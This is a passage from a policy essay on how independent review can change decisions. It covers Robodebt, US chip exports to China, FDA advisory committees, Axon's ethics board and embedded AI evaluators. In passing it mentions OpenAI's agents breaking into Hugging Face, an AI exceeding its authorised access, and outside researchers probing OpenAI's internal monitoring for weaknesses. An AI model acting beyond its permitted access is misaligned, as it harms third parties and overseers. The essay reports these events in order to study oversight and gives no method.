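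Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told FedScoop that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates could strongly influence who gets a job and still escape the requirements (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). The agency's distinction is reasonable in principle, but it depends on how carefully officials read, and they may read less carefully once they trust the tool. An agency could test this in a trial by putting known errors into some summaries and counting how many the officials catch.

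Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has found gaps in both compliance with federal AI rules and the rules themselves. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published none of its required AI inventories from 2021 to 2024. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that a GAO panel identified ten privacy challenges in using AI, and that GAO concluded the Office of Management and Budget's guidance fully addressed only two of them.

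### Canada's questionnaire

Canada decides how closely to examine a system by giving it a score. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, explains the scoring:

1. The answers about risk give a raw score of up to 169 points. They cover matters such as how long the decision's effects last, whether they are reversible, and whether people could exploit the system.
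2. The answers about mitigation, such as consultation and appeals, give up to 77 points.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score.
4. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives an impact level from I (little or none) to IV (very high).

The 80% threshold means that a single mitigation point can change the level. Suppose a project has a raw score of 90:

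| Mitigation score | Share of maximum | Final score | Impact level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 79% | 90 (53%) | III |
| 62 | 81% | 76.5 (45%) | II |

The level determines the department's duties. Systems at level II and above need peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Higher levels require more human involvement in decisions. Under the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must publish the assessment and at least a summary of the peer review before launch, so outsiders can object while the department can still change its plan.

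The instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department doesn't know the answer undermines the score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, but for questions about risk it means that an unknown risk is scored as a low one. Janssen's grades for assumptions, described earlier, handle this better because they treat missing evidence as a finding.

Compliance is less well documented in Canada than in the US. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that the country's employment and transport agencies, its veterans' department and its national police have used the questionnaire to assess systems. These examples don't show how many systems have gone into service without it.

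Canada's directive also covers automated systems that are not AI. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so the American requirements would not have applied to a system like the one behind Robodebt, perhaps the best-documented failure of automated government.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used no machine learning. A computer compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records, and where the two differed, it sent them a request to explain the difference. If they didn't provide payslips or other evidence, it spread the income in the tax record evenly over the period the record covered and calculated a debt from the average.

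Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging gave the wrong answer for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging over the year would assign them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so they would seem to have failed to report A$13,000.

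The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, developed the idea in 2014. It consulted the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation. In December 2014, lawyers there advised that calculating debts by averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, was warned in a briefing that the plan might need new legislation.

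The warning disappeared over the following weeks. The proposal that went to ministers for the 2015 budget said that no legislation was needed and that the method for calculating overpayments would not change. It also promised savings of more than A$1 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the most senior official in Human Services had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It also found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, because he didn't ask why the legal advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

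By late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old to prove that they didn't owe the money, and many paid because they couldn't prove it.

Several people and bodies had a chance to stop the scheme:

- In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme. The commission found that the departments had misled his office about the legal advice. His report criticised the scheme's fairness and usability but did not find it unlawful, and the government then cited it in the scheme's defence.
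- Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that year that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal. Decisions at that level were not published and bound nobody in other cases, so the department carried on.
- In August 2018 a law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version.

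Legal aid lawyers finally made the government address whether the debts were lawful by taking individual cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaging alone could not support a debt. That November the government stopped raising debts on this basis and conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato.

The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 said that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million of this. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Families told the commission about relatives who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and it was confident that there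 had been other such deaths.

### Why nobody stopped it

Robodebt easily passes the foreseeability test proposed earlier. The first legal warning was dated, specific and available to the people developing the scheme, and heeding it would have required them to change the law or drop averaging. A premortem would have added little because someone had already identified the fault.

According to the commission, senior officials were too eager to give ministers the savings they wanted, and some government lawyers did not insist on advice their colleagues disliked. Departments also routinely left unwelcome outside advice in draft, which let officials act as though they had received none. While designing the scheme, the departments consulted too little with welfare groups, which could have explained how irregular their clients' earnings were.

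When benefit recipients complained in the press, the office of the human services minister, Alan Tudge, gave journalists information about some of them. The commission called this an abuse of power. The disclosures probably discouraged other people from coming forward.

Canada's rules would have helped in some respects, because they require departments to consult their lawyers while a project is still a concept and to publish the assessment before launch. But Australian officials did consult lawyers early, and the scheme went ahead anyway. A stronger rule would require the department to attach the original legal advice to the proposal, with a written explanation if anyone later reached a different view. Ministers would then have seen that the lawyers' concern had been dropped without an answer.

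Robodebt also shows the limits of measuring accuracy. A department could have tested whether the computer divided each income correctly and found no errors, because the fault was in using the result as proof of a debt.

### Selling Nvidia chips to China

The American rules on agencies' AI, set out in an OMB memorandum, cover only the agencies' own systems and exclude regulatory action on AI that other people use. For example, an official who used AI to help decide export licences would probably have to assess the software, but the memorandum would not require anyone to assess the export policy.

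US policy on selling AI chips to China has changed several times since early 2025. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with earlier US limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in practice stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales.

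Supporters of the sales included Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the White House adviser David Sacks. They expected Chinese companies to buy the chips and remain dependent on Nvidia's software. They argued that a ban would give the whole Chinese market to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, which could use the revenue to catch up.

Opponents also expected Chinese companies to buy the chips. In July 2025 a group of former officials and security specialists, including former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter that the H20 would greatly strengthen Chinese AI and could help China's armed forces. They pointed out that the chip was very good at running finished models, though weaker than Nvidia's best at training new ones. Many opponents added that China would build up its own chip industry whatever the United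 States did.

On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and in the following weeks Chinese officials pressed companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia reported only about US$50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to match in January. Chinese authorities again held back. They first told customs agents not to admit the chips, then later allowed some purchases. In July 2026 H200 exports to China were still minimal.

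| What people expected | Held by | What happened by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies would buy American chips in large numbers if allowed | Both sides | They bought few of the chips that the US had reopened to them |
| Sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia | Supporters | Largely untested, because sales were so small |
| Sales would greatly strengthen Chinese AI | Opponents | Largely untested, for the same reason |
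| Beijing would promote its own chips whatever the US did | Many opponents | Consistent with events, though the earlier US restrictions may have made Beijing more determined |

Both sides argued mainly about what China would do with the chips and gave too little attention to whether its government would let companies buy them. Supporters can still say that the April ban taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, though nobody can observe what Beijing would have done without the ban.

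Beijing's policy may not be the only reason for the low sales. The United States granted licences slowly and with conditions, and some Chinese companies could rent better chips in other countries. The Chinese government may also have been holding out for Nvidia's newest models.

The reaction was broadly foreseeable. Bloomberg reported in September 2024, ten months before the US reopened sales, that Chinese regulators were urging companies to buy domestic chips instead of the H20. By the time of the H200 decision, American officials had also seen what happened to the H20.

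US officials may have undermined their plan by explaining it publicly. In July 2025 Lutnick said on television that the US wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting, and that this contributed to China's campaign against the H20. This resembles Merton's self-defeating prediction, because Beijing could avoid becoming dependent once it had heard the plan.

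A better forecast may not have changed the decision. If China refused the chips, the US lost little by offering them, and the offer was useful in trade talks, where Washington wanted access to Chinese rare earths. But officials who expected a refusal would have had less reason to claim that sales would hold back Huawei. Before announcing the offer, the administration could have used the forecasters or role-playing groups described earlier to estimate how likely a refusal was.

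### Comparing options before making a rule

For ordinary regulations, many governments require a regulatory impact assessment, in which officials compare the likely effects of a proposed rule with those of other options before adopting it. In the US, the requirement comes mainly from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. For a rule likely to affect the economy by US$100 million or more a year, the agency has to:

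1. explain what problem the rule is meant to solve
2. describe what would happen without it
3. estimate the costs and benefits of the rule
4. do the same for reasonable alternatives, and explain why the rule is better

In the United States, an office within the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews an agency's analysis of a rule and can send the rule back. The Administrative Procedure Act also generally requires agencies to publish a draft and consider public comments. In the European Union, a Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines the Commission's assessments and can require officials to improve a weak one.

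For the H20, such an assessment would have compared the ban with unrestricted sales, a cap on quantity, and sales only to approved civilian buyers. Officials would have had to estimate how many chips China would buy under each option. They could have compared the estimate with actual sales a few months later, before deciding about the H200.

Assessments don't always improve decisions. In 2008, the economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the evidence on American regulatory analyses and found that they were often poor and had little overall effect on policy, though they had improved some individual rules. Agencies sometimes choose a rule first and write the analysis to justify it, much as they have included weak alternatives in environmental reviews to make their preferred option look better.

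### Why security measures escape

American export controls avoid much of this process. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement for public comment and from most of its provisions for court review. Executive Order 12866 exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from White House review, but not rules on exporting non-military goods, so a major rule on commercial chips can still be reviewed.

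The government can also avoid that review by writing to a company instead of making a rule, as it did when it restricted Nvidia's H20 chip and in the Fable 5 directive. A letter to one company is not a general regulation, so the duty to compare options doesn't apply, however much the letter costs the company. Nvidia wrote off US$4.5 billion after the H20 letter.

Governments have several reasons for exempting security measures from review. Public notice gives the target time to prepare. Chinese companies, for example, placed large orders for Nvidia's H20 chip in early 2025 because they expected a ban. The evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages, so publishing it could expose sources. Officials who publish what a restriction is worth to them reveal what they might accept in exchange for lifting it. Some benefits, such as a lower chance of losing a war, are almost impossible to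 price.

These are good reasons to keep an assessment secret or short, but weaker reasons to skip it. Officials can compare three options in a classified memo without warning anyone. Urgency also becomes a weaker reason over time. It might excuse acting before assessing in April 2025, but the government had several months to consider the H20 before it reopened sales, and several more before it approved the H200.

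Critics also object that the exemption applies where a review would be most useful. The effect of an export control depends heavily on how foreign governments respond, which is hardly true of a safety standard for toasters. Companies and allies who could point out a mistake have no formal chance to comment beforehand, and the courts can do little afterwards. Officials also have an incentive to describe an economic measure as a security measure if doing so lets them avoid scrutiny. The government's share of Nvidia's revenue made it harder to dismiss the suspicion that they do this, since a payment does not make a dangerous export safer.

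Defenders reply that security agencies already debate such measures among themselves. These debates can work well when the departments disagree and the president wants to hear from them, but they are less reliable than a written requirement because a small group in a hurry can leave the others out. A government could keep the exemption from public comment but require a short classified comparison of options before the measure takes effect, or within 30 days in an emergency. It could also make each measure expire after a year unless officials compare what they expected with what happened.

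## What lets a reviewing body change a decision?

A written comparison of options changes nothing if the people who want the measure can ignore it. Government lawyers doubted Robodebt before it began, and it still ran for more than four years. Five properties make it more likely that a review will affect the decision:

1. Timing: the reviewers report before the organisation commits itself.
2. Access: they can see the evidence behind the proposal and talk to the people who prepared it.
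3. Independence: they do not answer to the proposal's owner or gain from its approval.
4. A required answer: someone with authority has to respond to their findings.
5. Power to delay or publish: they can hold up the decision or tell outsiders what they found.

A review can fail on any of these five properties. If a reviewing body has an 80% chance of succeeding on each, its chance of succeeding on all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If one of those chances falls to 20%, the total falls to 8%, so an organisation usually gains most by improving the weakest property. The calculation is too strict in one respect, because some properties can make up for others. For example, reviewers who can publish may get an answer even when nobody is obliged to give one.

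### Timing before commitment

Norway reviews its largest state projects twice. Since 2000, outsiders have had to check the cost estimate before Parliament approves the budget. In 2005 the government added an earlier review, before ministers choose what kind of project to pursue. The ministry that wants the project has to compare at least two concepts with doing nothing. Consultants under contract to the Ministry of Finance then examine the comparison and give their own recommendation.

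The evidence on costs is encouraging but limited. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology found that about 80% of the early projects finished within the budget Parliament had approved. However, Parliament usually sets that budget at a level the project has roughly an 85% chance of meeting, so it includes a generous reserve. There was also no comparison group of similar projects without a review. Most of these projects had gone through only the later check, so their results are weak evidence about the review of concepts. In 2017 Morten Welde and James Odeck found that estimates for Norwegian road projects often rose considerably before Parliament approved a budget, and comparing final costs with that budget misses those increases.

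The effect on the options chosen is less clear. Knut Samset and colleagues, who studied proposals that had gone through the scheme, found that planners often explored only a narrow range of concepts. The early review ensures that ministers hear outside advice while they can still easily drop a project, but they can reject that advice. In 2012, outside reviewers judged that a proposed ship tunnel at Stad, on the west coast, would cost more than it was worth, but the government included it in its transport plan the next year.

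Outside reviewers often report long after an AI developer has made its decision. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviews parts of Anthropic's risk reports. According to its list of publications, METR published its review of a section of the February 2026 report on 8 May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Comments that arrive two or three months later can improve the next report but come too late for any release that relied on the earlier one. METR also tests some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5, and those tests can affect the launch.

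### Access to evidence

Reviewers may not know that their evidence is incomplete. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there, but The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they spent six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have had to judge the incident from an incomplete record.

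The reviewers praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But a less persistent team might have missed the gaps, and a less cooperative company might have refused another visit. Reviewers therefore need to be able to report what a company withheld as well as what they found.

A decision review also needs different evidence than a safety investigation does. Janssen would give reviewers the strategy documents, the business case and the contracts with suppliers. In the hypothetical release of a flaw-finding model to 50 security firms, reviewers would want to read the firms' contracts and ask who chose 60 days, which transcripts of the model's behaviour would not show.

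### Independence from the proposal's owner

Janssen gives six conditions, any one of which should lead an organisation to treat a review as structurally compromised:

- The reviewers report to the owner of the strategy.
- Management can narrow the scope after commissioning the review.
- The reviewers have a financial interest in the plan going ahead.
- Management can edit the findings before the board sees them.
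- The reviewers cannot report that someone denied them access.
- The same party argues for the strategy and reviews it.

To prevent this, he wants a board's audit committee to commission the review and record its scope in the minutes. Managers may correct factual errors but may not soften or delete findings. The reviewers present their work directly to the committee and take no part in carrying out the plan.

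OpenAI's internal safety reviewers come close to meeting the first condition, because their department reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. An outside firm has a different problem if its owner has a commercial reason to want the company's products to succeed, as Accenture does with Anthropic. Accenture, a consultancy, owns Faculty, the AI business that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside reviewer who works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

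The criteria are strict and, like the rest of Janssen's model, untested. An employee who reports to the project's owner may still find the fault that matters. The checklist is most useful before a review starts, when the organisation can still change who commissions the review.

### A required answer to the findings

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on some drugs before it decides whether to approve them. The members read the evidence, question the company and the agency's staff at a mostly public meeting, and then give advice that the agency can reject.

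The FDA usually agrees with its advisory committees. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found that the agency departed from 22% of committee recommendations between 2008 and 2015. Joseph Daval and colleagues later studied drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and found a figure of 12%. The two studies covered different periods and counted different decisions. In the later study, the agency approved 97% of new drugs after a favourable vote and 33% of those the committee had voted against.

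These figures don't show how often a committee changed the agency's decision. Officials and committee members read much of the same evidence, so they might have agreed without a vote. The agency also chooses which drugs to refer and writes the questions. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021, so the committees' role could be shrinking even if the rate of agreement is high.

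The approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows how an agency can avoid answering its reviewers. In November 2020 the FDA's advisory committee considered whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, because it reduced deposits of the protein amyloid in the brain. The agency had not asked the committee to vote on that reasoning, and three members resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then limited coverage mainly to patients in trials, and the manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

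US law requires the FDA to document the reasons for its decision, but this does little to help reviewers if the reasons concern a question they never considered. An AI developer could require a short second review whenever a release's justification or intended use changes after the first review.

Janssen's decision record would make it easier to see when a review changes a decision. The board writes down which assumptions the reviewers tested, how good the evidence was, and how management responded. It then chooses to approve the plan, approve it with conditions, defer it, redesign it or reject it, and names the events that would require another review. The board can still disagree with the reviewers, but it must record the disagreement.

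### Power to delay or publish

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun weapons, had an AI ethics board that could only advise. In May 2022 the board considered a small police trial of a drone or robot armed with a Taser. Officers were to use it only when it might let them avoid firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial.

The majority based its decision largely on how police would behave. Axon was willing to adopt safeguards, and the board had drafted some, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement that police get approval from lawmakers first. But most of the board thought it irresponsible to deploy the weapon while some police agencies failed to enforce their own rules, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a summary of the resigning members' report. Members also worried that officers might use force more often if it seemed less dangerous.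 A literature review they had commissioned found mixed evidence on whether Tasers have this effect.

On 2 June 2022, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, linked to live surveillance cameras. Axon's AI ethics board had never evaluated this use. Before the announcement, members had pleaded with Axon to hold back, but it went ahead without the consultation it had promised, according to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June.

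Axon paused the project. *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (Police Magazine, 2022) quotes the company as saying that its announcement "was intended to initiate a conversation". Its chief executive, Rick Smith, had defended the drone only days earlier as a possible way to save lives (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). The vote had not stopped Axon, but the public resignations and the wider outcry apparently did, though their effects cannot be separated.

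The board's advice had sometimes worked before. Members credited it with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data. Advisers can influence a company that is willing to listen. When the chief executive is determined to go ahead, their only remaining leverage may be to resign, and those who resign lose access to the next proposal.

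Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. The resigning members later reported that the company was still promoting them at its conference, and The Markup (2023) reported that it later bought a maker of military drones.

A right to publish would have let the board warn the public without resigning. Members had only begun writing a public report when Axon made its announcement. A right to briefly delay the announcement of a new use, until the board had considered it, would also have helped, because Smith would have had to hear the objections before he committed himself in public.

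### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

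Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It accepted that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions, but reserved the right to approve reports from newer ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to have approval rights over their full text.

In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, is in this tier, reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish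 without approval. METR is in the highest tier, with similar rights to publish but much more access.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists these as customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the information.

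These terms meet Janssen's conditions on editing and on reporting denied access better than the terms of most corporate reviews do. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR's staff as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Reviewers may learn more from an employee's casual remark about a rushed test than from official reports.

OpenAI let one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attack its internal monitoring for three weeks, and they found several new weaknesses. This single project was a useful test of a safeguard, but it gave the two no standing role in later decisions.

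### The White House accord

The accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It has four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

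Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will help write the standards their own auditors use to judge them.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting, CNA reports. So in early December much of the system had yet to be set up. The deadline for hiring the auditor is also a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will check.

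The table scores the arrangements on their reported terms. "Not set" means that those terms do not cover the point.

| Property | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | OpenAI's pledge | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing before commitment | Partial: METR can follow development, but launches need not wait for it | Weak: it reviews a published report | Not set | Partial: monitoring covers training and deployment, with no set date for the audit |
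| Access to evidence | Strong, with a few exclusions | Weak: one narrow subject | Partial: both sides agree the scope beforehand | Not set |
| Independence | Partial: Anthropic chose METR but cannot veto its findings | Partial: Anthropic chose it and must approve publication | Partial: OpenAI chooses the assessors | Weak: each company hires its own auditor |
| Required answer | Not set | Not set | Not set | Strong on paper: the board committee must see that problems are fixed |
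| Power to delay or publish | Partial: it can publish but not delay | Weak: it needs permission to publish | Partial: it promises editorial independence, with redactions | Weak: auditors report to the committee |

METR can publish its findings, but nobody has to answer them. The accord's auditors will report to a committee that has to act, but they have no stated right to tell the public if it doesn't. Anthropic has signed the accord and admitted METR, so it could, without any new law, send METR's findings to its board committee and publish the committee's reply.

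The evaluators and auditors examine risks, incidents and controls, so neither arrangement is designed to review a decision to release a model. A board committee could ask management how others might react and which alternatives it had considered, but the accord does not require this.

Congress could strengthen the position of outside reviewers by passing the FRONTIER Act, a bill under which experts outside the companies would judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. According to an article supporting the bill (Fortune, 2026), the Act would create a market for these reviews. Whether that market produced honest reviews would depend heavily on who chose and paid the reviewers.

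### Will the company capture its reviewers?

A reviewer who depends on a company for access or income has a reason to avoid offending it. METR and Redwood have been frank about this pressure. They revised the tone and emphasis of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices.

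METR does sometimes disagree with companies. It judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of how staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed.

The best evidence on capture comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a two-year experiment with industrial plants, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about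 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

Measuring chimney smoke is easier than judging a risk report, so repeat checks may work less well on AI companies. Assigning evaluators at random would also be difficult while so few organisations are qualified. But companies could pay into a common fund, and someone outside the companies could choose among the qualified evaluators. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators ask for control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also oppose letting a firm evaluate a developer with which it has other significant business, a rule that Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic would break.

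Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance services and could gain from stricter requirements, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that repeating some of an auditor's work is a good way to check auditors.

### Does review become a ritual?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. They will receive about as many documents as its employees do and must also design their own tests. He says auditors of large organisations find real problems in the areas they reach, and people then mistake the result for assurance about the rest.

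His objection is sound if METR tries to cover everything. But six people could examine one release decision thoroughly, particularly if they choose it themselves and the company doesn't know in advance which one. Their report should list what they did not examine, so that readers don't assume they approved it.

Following individual findings would help show whether a review has become a formality, which counting meetings or reports cannot do. For example, if METR criticises a survey in one risk report, readers can check whether Anthropic relies on the same kind of survey in the next. A review can be useful without changing a decision, because some plans are already good. But if years of reviews never alter a date, a condition or an argument, the organisation should stop paying for them or give the reviewers more power.

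### Leaks

Companies fear that an evaluator might carry their secrets to a competitor. They have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators as they work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Watching evaluators could ruin their interviews, since an engineer is unlikely to criticise a launch while a colleague takes notes for management. METR has asked for private interviews with staff. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once is easier to defend, although it would tie up scarce experts and make it harder to compare companies.

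Evaluators can reduce the danger themselves. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Redactions are harder to judge when a trade secret may also be evidence of a risk. Letting the evaluator object publicly to a redaction helps, but readers cannot tell who is right without seeing the missing text. Someone trusted by both the company and the evaluator could read it and rule on the dispute. The same person could handle evidence about a rival's plans or a government's intentions, which a decision review may need but a company would rarely want to publish.

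### Who is responsible afterwards?

Decision-makers may use a review to avoid blame, as when the Australian government cited the Ombudsman's report to defend Robodebt. A chief executive could point to a clean audit after a release goes wrong, even if the auditors had examined only the monitoring system.

A veto gives reviewers a reason to be too cautious, because they may be blamed for approving a bad plan but seldom for stopping a good one. The person who proposed the plan may also take less care over it, expecting the reviewers to catch any mistakes. A power to delay the decision briefly avoids much of this, because reviewers can insist on a hearing while management keeps the final choice.

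Norwegian ministers remain responsible for choosing a project after consultants advise them, and a developer could follow the same principle. In the hypothetical release, the reviewers would report that nobody had asked the software makers whether they could fix the worst flaws in 60 days. The chief executive could still approve the plan, but would have to sign a statement explaining why 60 days was enough.
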